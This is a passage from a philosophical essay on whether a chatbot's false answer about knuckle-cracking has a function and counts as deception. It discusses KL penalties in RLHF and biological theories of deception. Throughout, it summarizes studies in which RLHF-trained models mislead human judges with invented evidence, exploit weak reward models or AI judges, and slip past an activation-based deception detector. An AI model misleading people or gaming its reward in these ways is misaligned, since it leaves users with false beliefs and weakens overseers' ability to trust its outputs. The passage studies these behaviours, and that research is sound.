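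These runs show that adding a KL penalty to the objective doesn't guarantee that old abilities will survive. They used supervised fine-tuning, though, so they don't establish that the penalty would fail in RLHF. Before crediting the penalty with maintaining a function, a philosopher has to show that it maintained the behaviour.

### A moving reference or a fading penalty

The results so far mostly concern whether there is a penalty, but developers can also change the penalty during training. Resetting the reference lets M decay even though the penalty is on throughout. When β is 1, resets bring M down to 0.04 in four rounds. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset the reference every 200 updates in their summarization experiments. If every round reached its optimum, M would be almost gone after four rounds, or 800 updates.

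In theory, M should fall along the same path if developers keep the original reference and divide the penalty's coefficient, β, by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on.

Ackermann and colleagues tried this schedule on Pythia 1B. It produced better summaries than a constant β but worse ones than resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a fading penalty towards the original model does not. They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a constant penalty of 0.06. After 1,200 updates, the two policies got fairly similar scores from the reward model used in training, but a separate, more reliable reward model scored the one trained with resets clearly higher.

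These experiments measured the quality of summaries, not whether pretrained habits survived, but they suggest that M's decay has to be measured rather than inferred from the formula.

If the reference is a blend of the starting model and the current policy, as in the method that He and colleagues use, M declines but doesn't disappear as long as the starting model keeps some weight. Suppose that the two have equal weight, β is 1 and training reaches the optimum in each round. M then falls to 0.40, then 0.29, then 0.25, and levels off at 0.21, the same value that a fixed penalty of half the strength would have produced.

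### Prompts that training never uses

If no training prompt is about knuckles, updates made for other prompts can still change M, and neither the reward nor the penalty corrects the change, however large it is.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the benchmarks for the models' earlier abilities also lay outside the training prompts. The models kept their programming ability, for example, while training rewarded only something else. These results are therefore evidence of inertia in the strict sense, since no recent selection acted on the answers the benchmarks test.

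The penalty might protect such behaviour indirectly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence from its starting point on the new task predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. In their language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. A penalty that reduces divergence on training prompts may therefore also reduce forgetting elsewhere.

A small experiment supports the idea that changing a network's outputs less during fine-tuning causes it to forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so each image had several correct labels. They used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would change the network's outputs least. The network forgot less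 about clothing this way than it did with reinforcement learning.

It is harder to say whether this carries over to a KL penalty on a large model. In *Towards Continual Learning*, the penalty applied to the new task, and the model still forgot its old abilities. A correlation between divergence and forgetting doesn't guarantee that every way of reducing divergence will reduce forgetting.

Even where the indirect protection works, it is a by-product. If a penalty on questions about cookery happens to preserve M, it selects the weights behind M, but not because of anything M does. On Griffiths's theory, M can therefore keep its function only while pretraining still counts as recent.

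Internal features are better placed than answers to keep a function without the penalty. A feature that tracks popular beliefs might help the model correct other myths that do appear in the training prompts. The reward would then maintain the feature for that use, and it would still be there when someone asked about knuckles. Its recent function would come from the training prompts, even if its most noticeable effect was on a question outside them.

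### When the weights are frozen

Developers normally stop updating a model's weights before they release it. The model still gives different answers to the same question, because it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. But giving an answer today doesn't make the model more or less likely to give it tomorrow, so the model no longer retains the variations that succeed.

Godfrey-Smith requires actual selection in the recent past. If "recent" refers to calendar time, a released model will eventually lose every function that training gave it, including that of giving correct answers, even though the model has not changed. This would be a strange result for a chatbot that people use every day.

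He could avoid it by comparing a released model to a single animal. Selection doesn't rebuild a tortoise's heart during the tortoise's life, but the heart's function is still to pump, because of selection on earlier hearts. On this view, functions can lapse over generations but not within a lifetime, so a frozen model would keep whatever functions it had when training ended.

Taken literally, Griffiths's definition goes too far, though it seems to give the same answer more easily. With frozen weights, the expected number of variants is zero, so no length of time is enough for a useless disposition to degenerate, and the clause about missing mutations isn't needed.

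But selection at any date would then count as recent. Suppose M had become a vestige after 10,000 updates of RLHF. Freezing the weights would make the recent period infinite, so it would include pretraining. M would then regain its old function just because training had stopped, which nobody should accept.

The problem disappears if we count the opportunities for decay since the relevant selection took place. RLHF provided 10,000 updates in which decay could occur, and the frozen period adds none. M remains a vestige, and a function that had not lapsed when training ended does not lapse afterwards. This departs from Griffiths's wording but keeps his reason for linking the period to the mutation rate.

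Selection could resume between versions of a model. Griffiths extends his idea of vestiges to artefacts, and gives the example of Maori pendants shaped like fish-hooks. People long ago stopped choosing the shape for catching fish, and it would have disappeared if it had not become decorative. A chatbot's habit could likewise pass from one version to the next after losing its original use, provided developers or users liked it for some other reason.

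Whether a pretrained function lapses depends largely on how developers make the next version. If they continue training the old model, the time since pretraining grows, and any function that depends on next-token training comes closer to lapsing. If they pretrain a new model from scratch, it may acquire its own disposition to give M through next-token training on the same mistaken articles. That disposition would have a new function of matching what people write.

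A defender of pretraining functions might therefore compare pretraining to an early stage of life, but the comparison supports a function only in the base model. Tadpoles need their tails in every generation, so the tails keep their function even though adult frogs have no tails. Similarly, each new base model needs to predict text well, however its developers train it afterwards. Whether the disposition to do so still has that function in the finished chatbot depends on what happens during RLHF.

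## What follows for whether a misleading answer is deceptive?

M is false, and someone who asks a chatbot about their knuckles may well believe it, but that isn't enough to make it deceptive. The usual definition of human deception requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Biologists define deception without intentions because they want to say that fireflies deceive. M is deceptive on some of their definitions, and those of philosophers who have followed them, but not on others, partly because only some of the definitions depend on M's history.

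### Deception without intention

Any such definition has to separate deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, illustrate the difference with tufted capuchin monkeys. Subordinate monkeys sometimes give the alarm call for predators when there are none, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A monkey that gives the call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator also misinforms its listeners, but by mistake.

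Biologists often start from the idea of a signal, which John Maynard Smith and David Harper define as an act or structure that changes other organisms' behaviour, evolved because it does so, and works because the others' response also evolved. The alarm call fits, since monkeys that fled when they heard it tended to survive. On the mainstream view, a signal is deceptive if it is false, the sender gains, and the receiver's response is bad for the receiver. This view depends on selection because an act or structure must have been selected for its effect on others to count as a signal.

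The philosopher Brian Skyrms needs no history. He measures the information that a message carries about a state of the world as

log₂ (probability of the state after the message / probability before it)

This is the same kind of ratio as in the KL penalty, but it compares a receiver's expectations before and after a message. A message misinforms if it makes the actual state seem less likely or some other state more likely. It is deceptive if it also systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver, compared with what each would get if the receiver responded in the best way to the actual state. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. These flashes meet all three conditions, so they are deceptive regardless of how they originated.

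Artiga and Paternotte's own definition brings history back and drops the costs and benefits. On their view, something is deceptive if and only if

- it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping someone from learning something; and
- it does in fact lead to such a state.

They mean "function" in the historical sense and adopt Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, so a function of misleading can lapse like any other. One of their examples is a cichlid fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead to attract small scavengers and then attacks them. They don't count this as a signal, because the scavengers' approach didn't evolve as a response to it.

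Artiga and Paternotte leave out costs and benefits because people tell white lies, which can help the listener and even hurt the liar. They found no such case in nature and had to invent some, so this part of their argument relies heavily on human examples. Leaving out costs and benefits is useful for language models, though, because it isn't obvious what would count as a benefit to a chatbot. The approach has also persuaded Vladimir Krstić, a philosopher of human deception. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he says that he had planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation until arguments by Don Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte changed his mind.

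### Three histories of M

Suppose first that M persists because it is typical text. Many people wrote it, pretraining made it likely, and nothing since has changed that. The training program never checked whether a reader believed M, so M can't have persisted because it misled readers. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, M is an error, like the mistaken monkey's alarm.

On Skyrms's definition, M misinforms. A user who thinks it equally likely that cracking one's knuckles does and doesn't cause arthritis might put the chance that it does at 80% after reading M. M would then carry 0.68 bits about the false state and −1.32 bits about the true one. But the model gains nothing from this, so M isn't deceptive. That could change if we counted the company as the sender, and if users who hear what they expect kept paying for the service. A change in the company's revenue would then make the same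 answer from the same model deceptive, which is a strange consequence of leaving history out of the definition.

In the second history, M persists because raters believed it and rewarded it. They may have already believed M before reading it, and rewarded it because it matched their view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias the reward towards such agreement, so that the trained model reinforces its users' misconceptions. Or the raters may have been unsure until M convinced them, perhaps by citing an invented study.

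M has the function of misleading only in the second case. If M had not affected what raters believed, those who already agreed with it would still have rewarded it, but those it had to convince would not have. Skyrms's definition counts M as deceptive in both cases if we treat reward as the sender's benefit and a wrong rating as the rater's loss, provided that M made the raters at least slightly more confident. It would fail to do so only if they were already certain.

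However, the reward model, not the raters, scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The argument that counted against the KL penalty then implies that training favours M for resembling answers that once convinced people, not for convincing anyone now. One reply is that developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that people's beliefs again affect which answers training favours.

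Another reply uses a definition of misinformation that Artiga and Paternotte allow: a state misinforms if a mechanism that should produce it only in certain circumstances produces it in others. A reward model should give high scores only to good answers, so a high score for M is misinformation. Training would have kept M because it produced this misinformation, and M would also mislead users. I think this makes M deceptive on their definition, but it is an odd kind of deception, because M was selected for misleading the reward model rather than the user.

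In the third history, the reward favours neither M nor D, and only the penalty keeps M six times as likely as D. The penalty favours M only because this keeps the model close to the reference model, so M is a false answer without the function of misleading. But if an earlier round of RLHF rewarded M for convincing raters, and developers then made the resulting model the new reference, the penalty would preserve an answer that once had a misleading function and, on Griffiths's definition, might still have it.

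The table is based on the assumptions that competing answers count as a population and that reward can stand in for the sender's benefit. It leaves out the company's revenue and earlier rounds of RLHF.

| Why M persists | Mainstream signalling view | Skyrms | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is typical text | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| It agreed with what raters believed | Deceptive, if approval counts as the response | Deceptive, if it made them more confident | Not deceptive |
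| It convinced raters | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| The penalty keeps the reference's proportions | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

Even a deceptive M might not last, because raters may find out that it is false and stop rewarding it. Biologists have similarly questioned whether deceptive traits are ever stable enough to have functions, since their victims keep evolving better defences. Artiga and Paternotte answer that a trait needn't be permanent or universal to be an adaptation, though it does need some history. They discuss a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal, and call this a collective error because the misuse hasn't spread on account of its effects. A policy that drifts towards M by chance would be in the same position until its success with raters started to sustain it.

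### Does training on approval favour convincing errors?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges. They used PPO to train two models, each on a different task. Llama-2-7B read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program.

For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because pilot subjects had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 problems per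 dataset, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in how often judges approved | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. To make the last two columns comparable, Wen and colleagues counted only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the models' arguments were less self-contradictory and contained better invented evidence, including statistics. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the judges accepted wrong answers much less often than after approval-based training. That control matters most for a claim about function, since it suggests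 that the models became more convincing because of what was rewarded.

A later critique casts doubt on how typical the training was. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model received none of the story. Fluri and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model.

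The critics' experiment didn't isolate the effect of the missing text. When they put the shortened stories back but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so some of the original effect may have come from the older model or other details. They also didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two setups. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that cutting the stories was realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either, and that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software.

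The critique makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF but a clearer example for the question about functions. A reward model without access to the story can reward an argument only for seeming right about it, so if such training gives arguments any function, that function is to convince.

An argument can convince people without misleading them. The model had to choose between two answers and was right about half the time, so its persuasive habits led judges to true conclusions as well as false ones. A general disposition to argue persuasively would therefore have the function of convincing people whether or not the answer is true. But M is always false, so it can't convince anyone without misleading them. An invented statistic also misleads readers, at least about whether anyone measured it.

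Later experiments fit this account of indifference to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested RLHF versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b and reports that training on people's preferences systematically made the models more indifferent to truth. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), which also had people question a shopping chatbot, decide whether to buy, rate their satisfaction, and rate it again after learning more about the product. The model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher, at 3.74, on the first rating, which its training had rewarded.

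Rewarding answers that people approve of doesn't always make a model more deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with versions tuned by RLHF. The tuned models were up to 70% less deceptive when giving nutrition advice and up to 24% less when asking for charity donations, but often more deceptive when selling a house or bargaining. Developers change more than one thing between a base model and its tuned version, so these differences may not all come from RLHF.

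*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for persuasion itself, which selects for influence more directly. After training, Qwen3 models of three sizes used more of the strategies that the researchers classed as misaligned, and an 8-billion-parameter model carried them over to other persuasion tasks. Combining a penalty for those strategies with a better starting model improved the balance between persuasiveness and good conduct. Unlike a KL penalty, that penalty targets how an answer persuades.

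#### Was a KL penalty in force?

The experiment with human judges probably used a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues say they followed common RLHF practice, which includes one, and Fluri and colleagues mention the KL penalty among the settings they had to adjust for their new model. The *RLHS* study used direct preference optimisation, whose objective includes a pull towards a reference model. None of these comparisons isolates the penalty's effect.

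*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did vary the penalty weight, training Llama-3.1-8B at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with an AI judge in place of people. Based on a stronger judge's scores, the policies exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent at every weight. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, the penalty prevented a collapse, so whether it helps seems to depend on the task and the judge.

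*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied false answers that a model made up and training then reinforced. After this training, models were less likely to choose "none of the above" when it was an option. A KL penalty also did little here, lowering the measure of memorisation by 0.52 points on average. So a false answer can persist because training once reinforced it, even with a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

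### A letter copied from a scammer

M probably spread among people who believed it, but some text spreads because it fools people. One example is a scam message that claims to come from your bank and warns that your account will close tonight unless you confirm your password. Scammers write such messages to mislead, and they reuse the versions that work. On Artiga and Paternotte's view, either the intention to mislead or the selection of versions that work would be enough to give the message the function of misleading people. The message works by looking like an honest letter from a bank, so it is a natural example for *Deception as Mimicry*, a later work that refines the functional theory with an account of mimicry.

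Suppose a language model trained on thousands of scam messages writes a new one. On Millikan's theory, its words inherit a function from their earlier use, and here that function includes misleading the reader. Selection among scammers keeps the function current.

The model's disposition to write the message need not have the function of misleading anyone. A shopkeeper who unknowingly hands out a forged banknote passes on something made to deceive, but isn't a forger. Pretraining favoured the message because it was common. It was common partly because it fooled people, but that explains where the text came from, just as the factory explains where the small balls in Sober's toy came from. A KL penalty wouldn't give the disposition that function either.

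So the message can be deceptive even though the model has no deceptive function of its own. It deceives if the user sends it to a pensioner who believes it, and the user's intention gives it a misleading function in addition to the one it inherited. If the user instead wants an example for a course on fraud and everyone knows what it is, nobody acquires a false belief, so Artiga and Paternotte's second condition is not met.

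The same reasoning could apply to M if the myth had begun with parents who wanted to stop an irritating noise and didn't care whether the myth was true. On a modern-history theory, M would still have lost the function of stopping the noise among people if those who later repeated the myth did so because they believed it.

### Does any of this matter to the user?

Someone who worries about their hands for years because of M is no better off if M was just typical text. One could object that a definition that calls M an error in that case but a deception in another ignores what users care about and gives companies an excuse.

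The objection is right about harm. The damage M does depends on how many people believe it and what they do as a result, and a company can be negligent about errors as well as deceptions. But Artiga and Paternotte's definition doesn't measure harm, since it counts a helpful white lie as deception. Knowing the answer's function helps explain why it persists and predict what would change it.

If M persists as typical text, a new model pretrained on more accurate articles should give it less often. If M persists because it convinced raters, it should be most common where raters can't check the facts, and it should come with whatever made it convincing, such as the invented study. Training with better-informed raters should then remove it. If only the penalty keeps M, developers could remove it by changing the reference model or by making the reward distinguish M from D.

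A model with exactly the same parameters, assembled by chance, would give users exactly the same answers, so a sceptic can reply that all this depends on the model's present dispositions. A finished model's history is only indirect evidence of what it will do tomorrow. History is more useful for predicting what another round of the same training would do, because the process that kept M would still be running.

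A model's training history may also affect which safety tests work on it. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing on a model that had become more convincing through RLHF. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.
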